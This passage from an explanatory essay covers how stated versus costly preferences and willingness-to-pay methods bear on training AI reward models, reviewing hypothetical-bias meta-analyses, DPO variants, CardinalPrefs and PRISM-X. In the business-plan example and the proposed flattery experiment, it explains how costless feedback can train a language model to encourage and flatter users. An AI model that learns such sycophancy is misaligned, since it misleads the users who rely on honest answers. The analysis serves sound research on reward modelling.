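Benjamin and colleagues covered far more aspects of life, 126 in all, with simpler questions. They asked 3,358 online workers to rate aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, and then to choose between small changes, such as a few more points of family happiness or a few more points of having their traditions honoured. The workers made more than a million such choices. They most valued the well-being of their families, financial security and health, and ranked status near the bottom. They valued a one-point improvement in their children's health 67 times as much as a one-point improvement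 in the average aspect, but a point of life satisfaction only about twice as much.

People may say that they don't care about status because it sounds better. To estimate this effect, the researchers ran another survey asking which aspects were most prone to such bias. Its results accounted for 15% of the variation in the values that people gave to different aspects. Much of the rest could reflect real priorities, but the estimate relies on respondents to recognise where others would be tempted to give a better-sounding answer.

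Governments face similar trade-offs when a policy would save lives but make people poorer. In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026) surveyed 20,000 people in seven countries and found that the typical respondent would accept at most about two years in poverty for one more year of life. Governments can't observe this figure in a market, so they have to rely on either hypothetical answers or an official's guess.

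### When each kind of evidence deserves more weight

To predict what people will do in familiar conditions, developers should give most weight to costly choices made in those conditions. For prediction, it doesn't matter whether habit, debt or duty explains those choices. A supermarket, for example, can use past purchases to decide how much milk to order without knowing its customers' ideals.

Inferring what is good for someone takes more care. A costly choice is strong evidence when the person has made it many times, knows what each option is like, could easily afford either, and does not regret it later. Buying bread every week comes close to meeting these conditions. Choosing a career usually does not, because most people do it only a few times and learn what the job is like after taking it. People can also regret time they spent on an app, even though they gave up other activities for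 it.

Stated preferences deserve more weight on questions of principle. One of the jobs Coyne describes for annotators is to represent the public in deciding how an AI system should behave, and charging them for their answers would give rich people more influence. Stated trade-offs are also the best evidence available for priorities such as longevity, if the survey makes people give up one good thing for another and repeats some questions to measure noise.

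When what people say conflicts with what they do, a change in their circumstances can help show why. If the lawyer pays off her debts, learns how satisfied her senior colleagues are, and gets an offer from a firm where everyone leaves at five, most of the competing explanations for her long hours no longer apply. If she still stays, her choice is much better evidence that the work or the money matters to her more than she said.

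## Whether answers change when the choice has a cost

To test whether real stakes change people's answers, economists ask the same question with and without them. The lawyer who says that her children matter most and then takes the job with long hours doesn't give us that comparison, because she answered one question about her values in general and another about a particular job. Her answers conflict, but they don't show whether she would have chosen differently if the job offer had been imaginary.

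### The usual experiment

Suppose researchers want to know what people would pay for a box of chocolates. They ask a random half of their subjects for the most they would pay, and the answers have no consequences. They ask the other half the same question, but tell them that their answers will determine whether they buy the chocolates with their own money. If the first group's average is 12 dollars and the second group's is 8 dollars, people overstate their willingness to pay by a factor of 1.5. This ratio is the usual measure of hypothetical bias.

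The second group needs a rule that makes the honest answer the best one. In a common procedure, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964, each person states the most they would pay, and the researchers then draw a price at random. Anyone whose maximum is at least as high as the price buys at that price, and everyone else keeps their money. A woman who values the chocolates at 8 dollars but says 12 may have to pay 11 for them. If she says 5, she may miss the chance to buy them for 6. Saying 8 avoids both mistakes, and a low answer cannot lower the price because the price is random.

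Paying real money in an experiment still differs from ordinary shopping. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, reviews studies in which people choose among options that differ in several respects, such as price and quality. Of these studies, 39 compared hypothetical choices with choices in another experiment, where at least some choices had consequences. Only seven compared them with records of what people did when nobody was influencing their behaviour.

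### How much people overstate

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that had used the same method to obtain both stated and actual values. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered 131 studies. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) reports Penn and Hu's main result as an almost twofold overstatement. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed this literature using 462 observations from 87 studies and also found that people overstate by a factor of about two.

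*The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) included only studies that asked people directly for a value, many of them about health or the environment. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) left out public goods.

| Meta-analysis | Data | Mean ratio of stated to actual value | Median or pooled ratio | Spread |
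|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 observations, 28 studies | 2.60 | 1.35 (median) | 0.76 to 25.08 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies | Almost 2 | – | – |
| Atozou and colleagues | 462 observations, 87 studies | 2.11 | 1.41 (median) | Standard deviation 2.44 |
| Kanya and colleagues | 159 comparisons, 50 papers | 3.2 | 1.79 (pooled) | 0.7 to 11.8 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 observations, 77 studies | – | 1.21 (pooled) | – |

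The means are much higher than the medians because a ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit. If five studies find ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 8.0, the median is 1.4, but the mean is 2.64, higher than four of the five results. Averaging ratios also exaggerates the bias when studies err in both directions. If people state twice what they would pay in one study and half of what they would pay in another, the two errors are equal and opposite, but the mean ratio is 1.25.

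Schmidt and Bijmolt avoided this second problem by averaging the logarithms of the ratios, which gives a ratio of exactly 1 in that example. They also removed two extreme results, including one in which people said they would pay $109 but paid $12. These decisions and the restriction to consumer goods probably explain much of the difference between their figure of 21% and the more familiar factor of two. The mean ratio is roughly two, but most individual studies find less.

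Some of the remaining gap has causes other than the stakes. Kanya and colleagues found that the hypothetical and real surveys being compared often differed in other ways. Murphy and colleagues rechecked an earlier meta-analysis and found that one of its main conclusions depended on two extreme values from a single study. That study had used an open-ended question for the stated values and an auction for the actual ones.

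The bias seems to grow with the value of the good. In Murphy and colleagues' model, people who say they would pay 10 dollars would actually pay about that much, while those who say 32.50 dollars would pay about half of what they say. Part of this pattern is automatic, because studies in which people exaggerate more also tend to have higher stated values. Schmidt and Bijmolt avoided that problem by measuring value by what people actually paid, and they also found more bias for more valuable products. They had predicted this because an imaginary purchase does not have to fit within a budget, which matters much more for a laptop than for a chocolate bar.

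#### Why public goods may fare worse

A gap between what people say they would pay for a public good and what they actually pay does not prove that the stated value was too high. In Paul Samuelson's standard definition, a public good is one that a person can use without leaving less for anyone else, such as national defence. When the payment is real, a person may pay less than the good is worth to her because she hopes that others will pay for it. People also rarely buy public goods, so they have little practice in putting a price on them.

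The evidence for a larger bias with public goods is inconsistent. Atozou and colleagues list three earlier meta-analyses that found significantly less bias for private goods, one that found no significant difference and one that found significantly more. Murphy and colleagues' analysis is among the three, but they call their own evidence weak. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio was 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public goods. The two differed mainly in their highest ratios, with a 90th percentile of 3.69 for private goods and 4.02 for public goods.

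### Hypothetical choices that predict well

People who exaggerate what they would pay for everything can still reveal which things they value more. Murphy and colleagues could explain 83% of the variation in what people paid, measured on a logarithmic scale, using only what they had said they would pay. This was partly because the goods' actual values ranged from 7 cents to $95.50, and even rough answers can separate cheap goods from expensive ones. It is much harder to tell from such answers which of two similar products people would buy.

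*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies that used hypothetical choices to predict whether each person would take up a treatment or preventive measure. The predictions were right for 89% of the people who took it up, but for only 52% of those who did not. The 52% figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 32% to 72%).

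These rates imply that a health service using the model would overestimate demand. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 people would accept an offer. Although the model would correctly predict acceptance for 267 of them, it would also wrongly predict acceptance for 336 of the 700 who would refuse. The service would therefore expect 603 people to accept, about twice the actual number.

#### Risk, patience and puzzles

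Stakes appear to matter less for some of the measures that behavioural economists use most. *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) reviews this evidence. In a standard test of attitudes to risk, people choose between two lotteries in each of ten pairs, and researchers count how often they choose the safer one. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found in 2021 that this count was practically the same with real and hypothetical money. They used a statistical test designed to show that two averages are close, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference.

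Studies of patience are less conclusive but reach similar results. A 2022 meta-analysis found no significant difference between how heavily people discount real and hypothetical future payments. Enke and colleagues gave people several kinds of puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, and found that payment made no significant difference to how many they got right.

This may be because these tasks give people little chance to look generous or agreeable. Extra effort may not help much with the puzzles, since someone who doesn't notice that the obvious answer is wrong has no reason to think again.

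Real stakes have more effect in other kinds of task. Fitzgerald counts 36 studies in a 1999 review by Camerer and Hogarth that compared results with and without real stakes. The stakes changed the typical result for at least one outcome in 26 of them. A separate review of 31 studies found that real stakes brought behaviour closer to what economic theory predicts in virtually all of them. This suggests that people make fewer careless choices when those choices have consequences, although Fitzgerald notes that researchers rarely calculate how much of the change in how widely results vary could be due to chance.

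### Bias in levels and bias in differences

Fitzgerald argues that most of these comparisons don't measure what researchers need when they want to know the effect of a change. Suppose a charity wants to know whether a photograph increases donations. It tests appeals with and without the photograph, using real or hypothetical donations. The table shows average donations in dollars, with two possible results for the hypothetical version.

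| | Without photo | With photo | Average | Effect of the photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real donations | 4 | 6 | 5 | +2 |
| Hypothetical, first case | 8 | 10 | 9 | +2 |
| Hypothetical, second case | 6 | 4 | 5 | −2 |

In the first case, people overstate their donations by 4 dollars on average, but the charity still judges the photograph's effect correctly. In the second case, the average hypothetical donation matches the average real one, but the charity would conclude that the photograph reduces donations when it increases them.

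We can write this as an equation. Let *D* be 1 for people who see the photograph and 0 for everyone else, and let *S* be 1 if the donation is hypothetical and 0 if it is real. The average donation is then

α + β₁*D* + β₂*S* + β₃*DS*.

The effect of the photograph is β₁ with real donations and β₁ + β₃ with hypothetical ones, so the bias in the effect is β₃. Most experiments on hypothetical bias measure only the difference between the hypothetical and real averages, which is β₂ + β₃/2 if half the people see the photograph. That difference can be any size whatever β₃ is, because it also depends on β₂. To estimate β₃, researchers have to vary both the photograph and whether the donations are real in the same experiment.

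Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that varied both whether the stakes were real and one other condition. In the first, people divided five euros between themselves and a stranger, and the money started in either their own envelope or the stranger's. The share they gave away was 9.3 percentage points higher with hypothetical money than with real money, but the effect of the starting envelope was 9.5 points lower. Using hypothetical money therefore biased the envelope effect about as much as it biased the share given, in the opposite direction. But the estimate of the bias in the envelope effect is imprecise and narrowly misses statistical significance.

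In the second experiment, people decided whether to buy yogurt, either in a virtual reality supermarket or from pictures and labels. Hypothetical stakes made them 18 percentage points more likely to say they would buy, but changed the effect of virtual reality by only about 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. In the third experiment, people estimated quantities between 0 and 100 after comparing them with an arbitrary number. Hypothetical stakes shifted the average estimate by about 6 points, but did not significantly change how strongly the arbitrary number influenced it.

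These results show that one kind of bias predicts the other poorly, but three experiments are too few to establish how often hypothetical stakes distort an effect. In a vaccination study that Fitzgerald cites, people's stated intentions to get vaccinated correlated strongly with whether they did. Yet a donation-based incentive significantly reduced stated willingness to get vaccinated and significantly increased actual vaccinations. Anyone using the survey to decide whether to offer the incentive would have made the wrong decision.

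#### Why this matters for a reward model

A reward model depends on differences. As the Bradley–Terry formula shows, the probability of picking answer A over answer B depends only on *v*(A) − *v*(B). Let *h*(A) be the amount by which a lack of stakes raises the apparent value of A. From costless comparisons, the reward model will learn a gap of

[*v*(A) − *v*(B)] + [*h*(A) − *h*(B)].

If people rate every answer more generously by the same amount when nothing is at stake, the second bracket is zero and the reward model is unaffected. If they exaggerate all values in the same proportion, every gap grows by the same factor, which a developer can offset through λ, as with a uniform change in noise. A high approval rate in costless feedback is therefore not a problem in itself.

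The bias causes trouble when it favours some kinds of answers over others. Suppose someone asks whether a business plan will work. A blunt answer that identifies the main flaw is worth 2 to them, and an encouraging answer is worth 1. If they had to act on the answer, they would pick the blunt one 73% of the time. If having nothing at stake adds 1.5 to the apparent value of the encouraging answer and nothing to the blunt one, the gap changes from 1 to −0.5. They then pick the blunt answer only 38% of the time, so the language model will learn to encourage people.

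### Remedies and their record

#### Making some choices real

The most direct remedy is to give people real stakes. Researchers can reduce the expense by honouring only one choice drawn at random, as Ellis and Huang did. An earlier, well-known version of the lottery test used the same method. Fitzgerald recommends it for researchers who cannot afford to pay for every choice, as long as they tell people honestly how it works.

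Fitzgerald supports this remedy more with its logic and long use than with tests. Most experiments that compare partial with full payment measure only the bias in levels, so they have the same weakness as the rest of the literature. The method also requires something that researchers can hand over, but Schmidt and Bijmolt point out that companies often have to ask about products that do not exist yet.

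#### Warning people about the bias

Researchers can also tell people about hypothetical bias and ask them to avoid it. Economists call this cheap talk, because nothing enforces the request. In one script, researchers tell respondents that 80% of people in an earlier survey said they would buy a product, but only 43% bought it when it went on sale. In other scripts, they remind people that money spent on one product can't be spent on anything else.

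Penn and Hu (2019) combined 67 studies in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* and found that such warnings reduce stated values by about 20%. If people initially state twice their true value, this brings them down to 1.6 times that value, which removes 40% of the excess. That is close to the 41% reduction that Crane reports from Penn and Hu's earlier analysis.

Individual studies disagree about whether warnings work. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined 12 studies that tested a warning and published its wording. Three found the warning effective, four had mixed results, and five found it ineffective. The warning's length did not explain the difference. Penn and Hu suggest that some warnings fail because there is little bias to remove. That fits one of the five studies that found the warning ineffective,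 which compared real and hypothetical choices of mandarin oranges and found no bias.

Stated values may also fall without becoming more accurate, since someone who hears that people usually overstate their values may just give a lower number. To check accuracy, researchers need a third group that makes real payments, and Xhakollari and colleagues call for more studies with all three groups.

Some of the mixed results matter for reward models. In a study of apples, the warning significantly changed the value people placed on only one characteristic. Among patients with rheumatoid arthritis, a warning affected how much they valued some treatment features but not others. If these changes reflect the size of the original bias, a lack of stakes can distort how people weigh the features of a single product, and this kind of bias does not cancel out.

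#### Asking how sure people are

Another remedy is to ask people who say yes how certain they are that they would really pay, for instance on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers then count a yes only if the person's certainty is at or above a cutoff. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would pay for a nature reserve, but only 30 really would. A cutoff of 7 might leave 42 people, a cutoff of 8 might leave 31, and a cutoff of 10 might leave 15.

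According to Crane, this method reduced the gap between stated and actual values by 99%. *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (2023) confirms that it is more effective than a warning and gives strong evidence that it can remove the bias completely or even overcorrect. But the researchers have to choose the cutoff, and they can't tell which one is better without knowing how many people would really pay. In the example, a cutoff of 8 gives nearly the true figure and a cutoff of 10 gives half of it.

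#### Making the answer matter

A different approach relies on respondents having a stake in a survey if they believe it may influence a decision they care about. Carson and Groves made this point about the belief, which economists call consequentiality, and Vossler and colleagues, among others, have developed it further. Researchers can try to create it by explaining who will use the results and for what. They can also ask people afterwards how much influence they thought their answers would have, and give less weight to those who thought they would have none.

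Crane reports that this remedy reduced the gap by 95%. However, a respondent who expects to influence the decision may have a reason to exaggerate. If a resident wants a new park and thinks the survey will affect whether the city builds it, but that she won't have to pay for it, her best answer is the highest amount the city will believe. She has a reason to be honest only if she also expects her answer to affect what she pays. Shoppers can have a reason to understate what they would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt note that people may answer strategically if they think a company will use their answers to set prices.

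The 95% and 99% figures also deserve some caution because they come from comparing different studies. Fitzgerald warns against treating such comparisons as experiments, because researchers do not choose their methods at random. Economists and psychologists, for example, tend to use different methods and recruit different kinds of students. The same caution applies to Atozou and colleagues' finding that the median ratio was 1.08 in observations with some remedy and 1.58 in those without. Still, the evidence is consistent enough that Haghani and colleagues recommend at least one remedy in every survey of this kind.

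### From priced goods to AI answers

None of the figures for overstatement can be used to correct a reward model. They measure how readily people agree to give up money, but an annotator who compares two chatbot answers isn't asked to pay for either. The meta-analyses of willingness to pay also cover products and services such as hunting permits, mosquito nets and yogurt, and were all published before chatbots were widely used.

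The reasons for the bias may apply to annotators more than its size does. People who imagine a purchase give too little weight to its price because they won't have to pay it. Annotators may similarly give too little weight to what an answer requires of its user. A long answer takes time to read, but an annotator on an hourly wage is paid for that time. Following advice to consult a lawyer means paying a fee, and following a fitness plan takes months of exercise. If this analogy holds, annotators making costless comparisons will favour thorough, cautious and ambitious answers more than users would. The five-euro experiment suggests that they may also favour answers that reflect well on themselves.

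However, the results for puzzles suggest that stakes will not help annotators who lack the knowledge to spot an error. Hypothetical bias is also irrelevant when an annotator's job is to apply a company's policy.

The remedies used in surveys are harder to apply to annotation. Survey designers can warn people about hypothetical bias and tell them which way to adjust their answers, but a developer can't do this for annotators without knowing which kinds of responses they favor when nothing is at stake. Surveys can also ask people how certain they are and count doubtful yeses as noes. A comparison of two responses has no such default, so the developer can only discard doubtful picks or give them less weight. That reduces noise, but it leaves the bias in place if annotators are confident about picks they would not make for themselves.

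Consequentiality is the easiest remedy to apply, since a developer can truthfully tell annotators that their labels will shape a product. But those labels will also affect what other people receive, so an annotator who takes this seriously may choose what she thinks is good for the public instead of what she would want for herself.

Giving people a real stake in their choice is harder with answers than with chocolates, because someone who has read both answers already has both and loses nothing by picking the worse one. The choice has an opportunity cost only if it determines something that happens afterwards. For instance, people could compare sample answers from two assistants and then spend a week using only the assistant they picked, or compare two travel plans and let an AI agent book the one they chose.

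By Fitzgerald's argument, such an experiment should vary a feature of the answers as well as the stakes. Researchers could prepare two versions of an assistant that differ only in how much they praise the user. Half the participants would have to use the version they pick, and the other half would pick one and then go home. If 60% chose the flattering version when nothing depended on it and 50% chose it when they had to use it, the lack of stakes would have produced a preference for flattery that disappears when people have to live with their choice. Each group's choices measure the effect of flattery, so the difference between the groups estimates the bias that matters for training a reward model. About 385 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points at statistical significance. The researchers would have to repeat the test for length, caution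 and any other feature they cared about, because a lack of stakes could affect each one differently.

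## Measuring how much people care as well as which option they pick

Even if real stakes made every pick honest, a pick would show only which answer someone prefers. Developers also need to know how strong that preference is, because training rarely improves every answer. A change that corrects the drug dose in one answer may make the poem in another clumsier, and the developer has to decide whether the correction matters more than the poem.

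### Why picks alone cannot settle trade-offs

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum prove that no training method can always find the model a developer would most prefer if it learns only from labels showing which of two answers to a prompt is better.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model A gives the right drug dose and writes a clumsy poem, while model B gives a wrong dose and writes a good poem. One developer runs a health service and values the right dose at 5 and the good poem at 1. Another runs a poetry website and values them at 1 and 5. Both label the right dose and the good poem as better, so their datasets are identical. A method that learns only from these labels has to give both developers the same model, so one of them gets the wrong model. More labels wouldn't help, because the two developers agree about every pair of answers.

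The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training picks the wrong model. It also matters only when there is a trade-off. If model A gave better answers to both prompts, the labels would be enough. To check whether trade-offs occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons ended higher than it started.

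The proof also assumes labels without noise. If people's picks were noisy in exactly the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and many people judged each pair, researchers could infer the gap in value between the two answers from the share who picked each one. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets usually have one label per pair, and that people can agree as strongly about a spelling mistake as about dangerous medical advice, although the advice matters far more. They also argue that the model is wrong because the values their annotators gave to improvements do not follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weaker, because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in the judgement of each pair but allows the gaps to have any distribution across pairs.

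Finally, the labels in the theorem only compare two answers to the same prompt. A developer could instead ask, "Would you rather correct this dose or improve this poem?" The reply is still a choice between two options, but the two developers in the example would choose differently.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators for their willingness to pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If *w* is that amount, the reward model minimises the average of

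(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) − *w*)²

instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. With one label per pair, the best-fitting gap is now *w*, whereas under the Bradley–Terry loss it is infinite. The new loss also gives important comparisons more influence. When two answers start with equal scores, the Bradley–Terry loss pulls them apart with a force of 0.5, whatever the comparison is about. The squared loss pulls with a force of 2*w*, which is 10 for an improvement worth 5 and 0.2 for one worth 0.1. Replacing each reward with λ log(π/π₀), as in DPO, gives a version that trains the language model directly.

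With enough of these labels, the method provably finds the best available model, but only under two further assumptions: an extra dollar is always worth the same to the annotator, and a model's value is the sum of the values of its answers. The second assumption poorly describes a user who abandons an assistant after one dangerous answer, because correcting only one of two such answers is worth little to that user.

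To test the idea, Whitfill and Slocum built a dataset called CardinalPrefs. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, made more than 25,000 judgements. They earned about $15 an hour plus bonuses for agreeing with one another, and reported that stating an amount made each comparison take roughly 6 to 10% longer. The amounts in the two published examples look sensible. An annotator gave 6.34 to a proper answer about data structures over one that was only an error message, and 0.13 to a slightly more formal explanation of the phrase "nuclear family". Some amounts are not in dollars, because the researchers also asked for values relative to a reference improvement worth 1. They divided each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale.

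In the most direct test, annotators judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. They picked the better answer to each prompt, stated how much the improvement was worth, and then said which model they preferred overall. The researchers used the labels for the three prompts to predict the overall choice. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. In those, the amounts led to an acceptable choice 44 times and the picks alone 16 times. (These add up to more than 48 because either choice counted as correct when the annotator liked both models equally.)

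This is good evidence that the amounts contain information about priorities that the picks lack. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results. The same annotators also supplied the amounts and the overall choices, so they may have tried to make their choices match the amounts they had just given.

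The researchers then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on the full dataset. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge whether each improvement was in substance or style.

| Measure | DPO, picks only | Version with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer, all held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, improvements of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
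| Same, improvements of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The version with amounts was hardly more accurate overall, but it did better on the pairs that annotators cared about and worse on style, as the theory predicts. The differences are mostly small, and the paper reports no significance tests. They also depend on λ. When λ was ten times smaller, accuracy weighted by amount was 75.6% for the version with amounts and 47.2% for the version without.

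### When inflated bids change the outcome

The annotators in CardinalPrefs never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing Murphy and colleagues' meta-analysis to argue that stated and real payments are not very different. But the average ratio of stated to real payments doesn't show whether people exaggerate some kinds of improvement more than others, which is the kind of hypothetical bias that distorts a reward model.

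Suppose a developer can either make one safety fix, worth 5, or make two style fixes, worth 2 each.

| How annotators bid | Safety fix | Both style fixes | Developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 5 | 4 | Safety |
| Every bid doubled | 10 | 8 | Safety |
| Only style bids raised by half | 5 | 6 | Style |

The order stays the same if annotators double every bid, but it reverses if they raise only their style bids by more than 25%. The developer then makes the same mistake as someone who counts each pick as one vote, because the style fixes improve two answers and the safety fix improves one. Dividing each annotator's bids by their standard deviation would undo the doubling but not this distortion, because it leaves the ratio of 5 to 6 unchanged.

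### Why honest bids are best when the price is real

Economists would deal with this by making people pay, for instance through the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism used in the chocolate experiment. Each person makes a bid, a price is drawn at random, and anyone who bid at least that price buys at that price. A little algebra shows how strong the incentive is to bid what the item is really worth to you.

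Let *v* be what the item is worth to a bidder, let *b* be the bid, and let every price from 0 to *M* be equally likely. The bidder gains *v* minus the price whenever the price is below *b*, so the expected gain is

(1/*M*) × (*vb* − *b*²/2).

Its derivative is (*v* − *b*)/*M*, which is zero when *b* = *v*. Compared with an honest bid, any other bid loses an average of

(*b* − *v*)²/(2*M*).

Bidding one's true value, *v*, remains the best strategy however the researcher draws the price, as long as the bid cannot affect the price. The bid determines only whether the purchase goes ahead, and someone who bids *v* buys at every price below *v* and at none above it.

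However, the formula shows that the incentive to be precise is weak. If prices run up to 15 dollars, someone who values the item at 8 dollars loses an average of 53 cents by bidding 12 dollars instead of 8, and only 13 cents by bidding 10. A researcher who wants to measure small differences should therefore use a narrow range of prices. The expected loss also shrinks in proportion to the probability that the sale goes ahead, and if it never goes ahead, every bid is equally good.

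Since nobody needs to buy a chatbot answer they have already read, researchers have instead asked people to bid for access to an assistant.

### Bids for AI assistants

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each participant talked to four assistants without knowing which was which. One was a generic model, one was fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings, one was fine-tuned to adapt also to the participant's own ratings, and one was given a description of the participant in its instructions. After each of four conversations, participants ranked the assistants, rated them from 0 to 100, and bid up to 10 dollars for a weekly subscription to each.

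The average bid was $2.96, and 18% of bids were zero. Compared with the generic model, participants bid 43 cents more for the personally tuned assistant, 33 cents more for the one tuned on everyone's ratings, and 22 cents less for the one with the description. The ratings put the assistants in the same order. A participant's highest rating and highest bid went to the same assistant 72% of the time, slightly more often than their ratings and rankings agreed (69%). So the bids mostly confirmed the ratings, but they also measured the differences in dollars, which a company could compare with the cost of running each assistant.

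Participants' behaviour agreed much less with what they said. Kirk and colleagues recorded which assistant each person wrote to first after seeing the opening replies, how many messages they sent to each, and how much they typed. These measures gave the same favourite as the ratings, rankings and bids only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for two random picks from four assistants.

This result is a stronger argument against using message counts to measure preference than against using bids. The researchers paid participants for their time and asked them to talk to all four assistants, so participants gave up little by sending a message to any one of them. Someone may also write more to an assistant because it is interesting or because it has not yet answered the question.

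The instructions told participants that the researchers would draw one assistant at random and sell access at cost to anyone who had bid enough. Participants learned only in the debriefing that the researchers could not provide subscriptions. Those who believed the instructions had a reason to bid honestly, but nobody bought anything. Some also misunderstood the rules. Participants bid about 50 cents less for each test question they answered correctly about what a bidder would pay. Because every participant bid on all four assistants, adjusting for this could hardly have changed the estimated gaps between them, and it did not. To find out whether confusion distorts the gaps, researchers would have to estimate them separately for people who did and did not understand the rules.

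#### Whether people would pay for better prose

Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, tested whether people would pay more for text they find beautiful. With the models' names hidden, 117 Americans recruited through Prolific rated four leading late-2025 models on their responses to requests for an explanation of opportunity cost, an email to a manager and holiday advice. They then chose one model and bid up to $15 from a bonus allocation for premium access to it. The average bid was $6.70. Perceived beauty was the average of prose quality and originality ratings on a seven-point scale. Each additional point was associated with a bid 52 cents higher, but the association was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.43).

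Users may still value beauty despite this result. The standard error was 65 cents, so the data are compatible with anything from a discount of nearly 80 cents per point to a premium of about 1.80 dollars. Bids were not significantly related to clarity, tone and conciseness either, though users presumably care whether an answer is clear. People who rated an answer as beautiful also tended to rate it as clear (the two indices had a correlation of 0.74), which makes it hard to price either quality separately.

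A comparison with *PRISM-X* suggests why the estimate is so imprecise. Each of Karim's participants made one bid, so the analysis compares bids from different people, who may differ in income or general willingness to pay. In *PRISM-X*, stable differences between people accounted for about 60% of the variation in bids left after accounting for assistants, topics and technical errors. Because each participant bid on every assistant, the researchers could remove those differences and measure a gap of 33 cents to within about 9 cents. Anyone who uses bids to train a reward model should likewise have each annotator value many improvements.

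Karim did not carry out the sales, and acknowledges that this makes the bids hypothetical or only weakly incentivised. CardinalPrefs, *PRISM-X* and *Artificial Aesthetics* therefore all lack the real sales that make honest bidding optimal. Researchers could add them by randomly drawing one assistant and one price for each participant. If the participant's bid was at least that price, the researchers would deduct the price from a bonus and provide a week's access to the assistant.

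### Grades, agreement and points

A simpler approach is to ask annotators whether the chosen answer is slightly or clearly better. These grades are hard to turn into numbers, since one annotator's "clearly" may be another's "slightly". Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid assigning numbers and compare grades only within each annotator's work. They train the reward model to score the two answers in a comparison further apart when the annotator graded the difference as clearer.

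Suppose one annotator calls one preference clear and another slight, and the reward model gives these two comparisons gaps of *s*₁ and *s*₂. Training maximises

exp(*s*₁)/(exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + 1) × exp(*s*₂)/(exp(*s*₂) + 1).

The first fraction rewards the model for giving the clear preference the larger gap. The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which pushes both gaps above zero so that the chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry probability.

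Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers and four people judged each pair. Using the grades raised the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41). Ranking the comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points, and matched the score from ordinary training while using about 30% fewer pairs. The researchers suggest the grades helped little because annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer an answer are noisy, and because one grade was much more common than the other, which left few comparisons to rank. Meta's decision to drop graded margins for Llama 3 also suggests the benefit is modest.

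Agreement is more useful in this test, but it requires several annotators per pair. It also cannot distinguish the spelling mistake from the dangerous medical advice, because annotators agree on the better answer in both cases. A reward model can raise its benchmark score by picking the better answer more often, without learning which improvements matter most.

Whitfill and Slocum suggest two other methods for future work, fixed budgets and lotteries. With a fixed budget, an annotator might divide 100 points among several improvements. Someone who values the safety fix at 5 and the style fixes at 2 each would give them 56, 22 and 22 points. The fixed total prevents the annotator from doubling every value, but they can still exaggerate the value of each style fix by half. The split is then 45, 27 and 27, so the style fixes again win together. Budgets also make it harder to compare batches.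 An annotator given three trivial improvements of equal value would give each 33 points, more than either style fix received. The developer could link the batches by including the same reference improvement in each one.

A researcher can use a lottery to measure how strongly someone prefers an option by how much risk they will accept to get it. An annotator might choose between an assistant that certainly has both style fixes and one that has the safety fix with probability *q* and otherwise no fix. If the safety fix is worth 5 and the style fixes 4 together, the two options are equally good when 5*q* = 4, so *q* is 0.8. This method doesn't depend on how much a dollar matters to the annotator. It could also have real stakes if the researcher ran the lottery and the annotator had to use the resulting assistant. But it relies on people weighing probabilities correctly, and an annotator who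 dislikes risk may choose the certain style fixes even when *q* is 0.9.

Researchers can ask people directly which of two improvements they would rather have, without using money or probabilities. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength of preference is enough to determine cardinal values, apart from the zero point and the unit. These questions take longer to read because each involves two prompts and four answers, and the choice still has no consequences for the person unless they receive the improvement they choose.

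### Response times

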